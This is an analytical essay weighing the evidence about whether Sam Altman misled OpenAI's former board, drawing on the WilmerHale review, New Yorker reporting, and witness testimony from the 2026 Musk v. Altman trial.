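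The interview left the reviewer with a slightly better opinion of Altman. Toner had had months to prepare, yet it contained no "smoking gun" and included the Y Combinator mistake. The reviewer also guessed that a journalist could find at least five employees at almost any large company who would anonymously call its chief executive manipulative. Named witnesses deserve more weight, and the post highlights one, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years. Irving wrote that Altman was always nice to him but had "lied to me on various occasions."

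This is a sensible way to test individual accusations. It works less well for a pattern, as the reviewer acknowledged, and Mowshowitz gave the pattern much more weight. He thought the silence about ChatGPT would have been forgivable in isolation, and that the Startup Fund was potentially a very big lapse. But he considered it worst to lie to directors in order to change who sat on the board, since a chief executive who does that is interfering with the body that is supposed to supervise him. He believed Toner's claim that Altman had done this, while the reviewer wanted documents to support it.

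Some people who thought well of the old directors still criticized how they had handled the firing. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that they had meant well and did not deserve to be "hated or ostracized." He thought Altman's conduct was not bad enough to justify firing him, though the decision was not unreasonable. But he also thought the board owed employees and others with a stake in the company a clear and convincing explanation. Employees had made the same complaint in their letter of November 2023, writing that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" despite many requests.

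Achiam's criticism holds even if everything Toner said was true. If the board had shown staff the screenshots it had received, or described the attempt to remove Toner, some employees might have hesitated to sign. The board probably had reasons for caution, including the privacy of the executives who had spoken up. But the directors had weeks to plan, and by May 2024 their explanation had to compete with those other people had been giving for six months.

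### What the WilmerHale review can prove

Both sides repeatedly referred to WilmerHale's review. When OpenAI published the findings in March 2024, Bloomberg Law's headline, *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), was more favorable to Altman than the findings were. In the article's first sentence, Bloomberg Law more carefully reported that he had been cleared of wrongdoing that "would have mandated" firing him.

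WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." Some of his defenders on LessWrong reasoned that lying to a board always requires dismissal, so the lawyers must not have established that he lied. But the reviewer there thought that "mandate" probably referred to a legal requirement, and was not sure that lying to directors would create one. Boards can usually choose whether to keep a chief executive who has misled them, and WilmerHale said that this board had broad discretion.

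Marcus drew the opposite conclusion from the same summary. Since OpenAI had reported a breakdown in trust and had not called it imaginary, he thought it safe to conclude that Altman's actions had played some part. His conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow from the summary, because directors can also lose trust in someone they have misjudged.

After the summary came out, Toner and McCauley issued a joint statement, which Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024) quoted. They said they had told WilmerHale's investigators that no one should accept "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight." WilmerHale had therefore heard the accusation of deception from two of the people who made it, but OpenAI published no finding on whether it was true.

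The LessWrong reviewer argued in the review's favor that at least five directors had presumably read the full report and still wanted Altman as chief executive, which they would have been unlikely to want if it described egregious behavior. This inference was reasonable in 2024, but it assumed that a report existed.

The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation found that the inquiry had produced no written report. According to Techzine, six people involved in the inquiry said it seemed designed to limit transparency, and it ended without clear findings on the allegations about Altman's integrity. Metz (2025) reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* that Summers, who had by then left the board, did so for an unrelated reason, the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

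The people who called the inquiry opaque may have had their own grievances, and a company under investigation can have ordinary legal reasons for not putting its lawyers' conclusions in writing. But the lack of a report hurts OpenAI too. The three directors who joined in March 2024 had to depend on what others told them about the findings, and the company cannot now produce a document that clears Altman. If The New Yorker is right, the review is weak evidence either way on whether he misled the old board.

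The magazine also had the kind of evidence that the LessWrong reviewer had found missing two years earlier. Sutskever had compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents for the old board, and one of his memos listed "Lying" first among Altman's alleged faults. Techzine relayed allegations of varying seriousness: that Altman had offered the same job to two people, told conflicting stories about who would appear in a livestream, and lied about safety protocols. The last matches what Toner said in her interview. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted Farrow and Marantz's description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations."

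Marcus wrote in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that the reporting made the case against Altman "significantly more strongly." The reporting did strengthen the case, mainly because messages written at the time are harder to dismiss than memories. But Sutskever chose which messages to include while making a case to directors who could fire Altman. Dario Amodei, whose notes The New Yorker also used, wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." He and Sutskever now each run a competitor to OpenAI. Their notes predate those companies, so commercial rivalry can't explain what they wrote, though personal rivalry inside OpenAI might.

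## What sworn testimony and documents added

In Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the charitable mission he had funded in order to enrich themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. Altman's honesty became an issue because the case depended partly on what the founders had told one another years earlier. Musk's lawyers used Altman's 2023 firing to argue that jurors should not believe him.

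The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. People who had mostly spoken through lawyers or unnamed sources had to answer questions under oath, and the public could read some of what they had written at the time. Musk had his own reasons for dwelling on Altman's firing. He owned a rival AI company, xAI, and according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit conversion and remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs. Jurors saw much of the evidence about the old board in video clips of depositions, sworn interviews that lawyers conduct before a trial.

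### Sutskever's memo

Ilya Sutskever's deposition on October 1, 2025, centered on a 52-page memo about Altman that he had sent to the three outside directors before the firing. On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying," of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He testified that this had been his view at the time and that he had wanted the board to fire Altman.

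The outside directors had asked Ilya Sutskever for the memo about Altman. He had already discussed Altman with them when one of them, most likely Adam D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said it had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam," which happened after several directors left in quick succession. Loeber had guessed this the day after the firing, arguing that the empty seats had mattered. The testimony also means Sutskever was gathering evidence for a conclusion he had reached long before.

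OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever where the evidence in his memo came from. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever also wrote, for example, that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never checked with Lightcap. In the memo, he suggested that the directors talk to several people who might know more, but he did not know whether anyone had. When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to those people himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

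Sutskever's testimony was most damaging to the old board when he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this" and called the process rushed and the directors inexperienced. But he also said he had learned no new facts that changed his view. Some of the memo did rest on his own experience. He testified, for example, that Altman had told him and his colleague Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

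Sutskever's testimony was also awkward for Toner. He thought her paper praising Anthropic was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and he had at one point told Altman that he supported removing her or asking her to leave. So if Altman told other directors that Sutskever wanted Toner out, that may have been true. However, the lie that The New York Times reported was about McCauley's view.

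Sutskever also confirmed that Toner had told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission, and recalled that she had put it even more directly. He said the directors held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. Eddy brought up Toner's past work at Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. All this gives readers a reason to ask about Toner's motives, but the merger talks began only after the vote, and none of it is evidence that Altman was candid.

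Sutskever now runs a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, but he still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. Those ties to OpenAI gave him some reason to go easy on Altman, so it matters that he did not disown the memo. He confirmed in court on May 11, 2026, that he had written it, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. He said he had signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed, and on that account he was not retracting the memo.

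### Murati and the safety review

Murati had firsthand knowledge of an episode that Sutskever knew about only through her. It involved the deployment safety board's review of a new model, which The New Yorker identified as GPT-4 Turbo. In a video deposition that jurors watched on May 6, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department did not think the model needed that review. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

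Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who led the legal department. She found that his statements and Altman's "were not the same thing," according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. By her account, she then made sure the model went through the review.

Murati's testimony is better evidence than anything Toner offered in 2024, because Murati heard Altman's statement herself and checked it soon afterward. But Altman could have misunderstood Kwon, and Murati called the difference between the two men "misalignment," which is milder than "lie." Altman also made the statement to her, not to the board. Her testimony makes it somewhat easier to believe Keach Hagey's story that Altman misinformed the directors themselves about the GPT-4 enhancements, but does not confirm it.

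Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, which is hard to reconcile with her account. Molo presented his version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was assuming that Molo's version was true, and he estimated that he had earned at least $300,000 from the case.

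Asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the fall of 2023, Murati said, "Not always." She agreed that he had undermined her and pitted executives against one another. She complained of his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person," as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

Even so, Murati had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing. Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that she described her concerns as "completely management related." So the person with the best firsthand evidence did not think it called for his dismissal. A chief technology officer can perhaps put up with a boss she has to double-check, but outside directors see much less of the company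 and have fewer ways to check.

Murati now runs her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. She also has a personal interest in how people remember her part in the firing, because she denied much of it in March 2024. Her lawyer said then that she had not approached the board to get Altman fired. Murati told staff that she had "fought the actions aggressively" and publicly accused former directors of trying to make her a scapegoat, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved in Sam Altman's firing* (2024).

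The trial documents support much of Murati's account. In September 2022 she wrote a list of complaints about Altman's management and apparently shared it with him directly, which fits her statement that she told the directors nothing he did not already know. After the firing she texted Altman that she was "hoping Satya [Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive] can help undo this." Field also noted that Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter.

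Murati's 2024 statements, including her message to staff, left out how much of the case against Altman had come from her. Sutskever, who received her screenshots, was a director, and he thought it likely that he had shown her the finished memo, though he did not definitely remember doing so. Toner testified that the directors' conversations with Murati had been "a significant factor" in their decision. The lawyer's denial can still be literally true, since Murati could supply evidence against Altman without asking anyone to fire him.

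### Toner and McCauley under oath

Jurors watched Toner's deposition on the same day as Murati's. Much of it repeated her 2024 interview, this time under oath. She said again that she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She added that Altman's silence had not surprised her. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported that this was because she was used to the board not being informed. Her explanation makes it less likely that Altman went out of his way to hide ChatGPT, but a board that no longer expects to hear about product launches is poorly placed to oversee the company.

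Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the firing. The directors were reacting to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that the starting point was Sutskever reaching out with his own concerns. In her 2024 interview, Toner had not named the executives who complained, but in her testimony she said that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. She was scathing about Murati's conduct after the firing, saying that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind."

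The remark is also an excuse, and Toner has an obvious interest in an account that puts some of the blame on someone else. The firing might have held if Murati had told the staff what she had told the directors, but the directors had made her interim chief executive without first making sure that she would defend their decision.

McCauley's deposition followed on May 7. She had joined the board in November 2018, "cautiously optimistic" that its structure could resist pressure from investors. By 2023, she testified, the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She witnessed those doubts firsthand, but other parts of her testimony, as The Mendocino Voice described them, were hearsay. She said the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, and that after the firing it heard he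 and Brockman were phoning employees about "an evil coup." Like Toner, McCauley had lost her board seat because of the decision she was defending.

Molo later told Altman that seven former OpenAI officials had called him untrustworthy, according to DW. The accusations were not all independent. Toner and McCauley relied partly on Sutskever's memo, and Sutskever relied heavily on Murati. When several of them describe the GPT-4 Turbo episode, they are mostly repeating one person's account. Their general distrust of Altman had a broader basis because each of them had worked with him for years.

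### Zilis, and the director who stayed

Toner's account of the ChatGPT launch was supported by testimony from Shivon Zilis, who was a director at the time but had no part in firing Altman. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT's release "without any semblance of board communication," Khaleej Times reported. She left the board in March 2023, so this concern must date from long before the vote to fire Altman, and the directors did not invent it afterward. Her account also fits poorly with Altman's 2024 remark that OpenAI had talked a lot with the board about a release plan, unless that plan was too general to mention ChatGPT.

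Few witnesses could have closer ties to Musk than Zilis, who works for Neuralink, his brain-implant company, and is the mother of four of his children. She was at first a co-plaintiff in the lawsuit, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and OpenAI alleged that she knew about his plans for a competitor while she was still on its board. There were also questions about her own candor. Brockman testified that she had denied having a romantic relationship with Musk, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and that he and Altman had persuaded other directors to let her stay. I would not put much weight on the ChatGPT story on her word alone, but Toner had told it two years earlier and does not share those ties.

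Adam D'Angelo did not testify, as far as the trial coverage shows. He would have been an unusually useful witness because he voted to fire Altman, probably asked for the memo, and then worked with Altman on the new board. He was still on the board in May 2026, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me,’ OpenAI’s Greg Brockman*. Altman was not the only insider who wanted to change the board in 2023. Brockman testified that he had once supported removing D'Angelo, or at least keeping him out of some decisions, because Quora had launched a competing chatbot. He had also supported removing Toner but did not say why.

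### Altman's defense

Altman testified on May 12. When his own lawyer questioned him, he said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and added that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" that had led to his firing. Under cross-examination, he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

In 2024 Altman had said that he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. "Misunderstandings" is a better answer, because with it he allows that the directors may have come away with a false impression and denies only that he meant to mislead them. If jurors believed him, this would answer the charge of lying, but it would not show that the directors had the information they needed, because a chief executive can also leave a board badly informed through haste or carelessness.

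Under questioning by Molo, Altman admitted that he had heard people he did business with call him deceptive and a liar. He also agreed that there had been "a breakdown of trust" with the board, though he also called it "a big difference of opinion." When Molo asked about McCauley's accusation of a "toxic culture of lying," Altman said he was not aware of it "in those words," according to KTVU. This answer is strange because news outlets had widely quoted the phrase from her and Toner's article in 2024. Altman did not admit in these answers that he had lied to the board.

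Altman confirmed that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, Bloomberg reported. This interest is separate from the OpenAI Startup Fund and does not contradict OpenAI's explanation of the fund. But Toner had said that Altman constantly told the board he had no financial interest in OpenAI. If he used those words while he held the Y Combinator interest, they were inaccurate, though perhaps nobody thought the inaccuracy was important. His statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI is easier to defend, because he did not own any directly. Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* that Musk's lawyers also brought up OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a stake, including the fusion company Helion.

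Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, testified just before Altman. He could describe Altman's conduct toward the new board, but he had joined after the firing and had no firsthand knowledge of what Altman had told the old one. The same was true of Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined the board in August 2024. Kolter testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, which is relevant to Musk's claims but hardly relevant to Altman's candor in 2022 and 2023.

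### The verdict

On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reach a verdict for OpenAI. They found that Musk had sued too late, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The legal time limits for his claims were two to three years. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

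Because Musk sued too late, the jurors did not need to decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity. They also did not decide whether Altman had misled his directors, which was never one of Musk's claims. KTVU listed the claims against OpenAI and its leaders as breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The testimony about the firing was meant to help jurors judge Altman as a witness, and they could have reached the same verdict whether or not they believed him.
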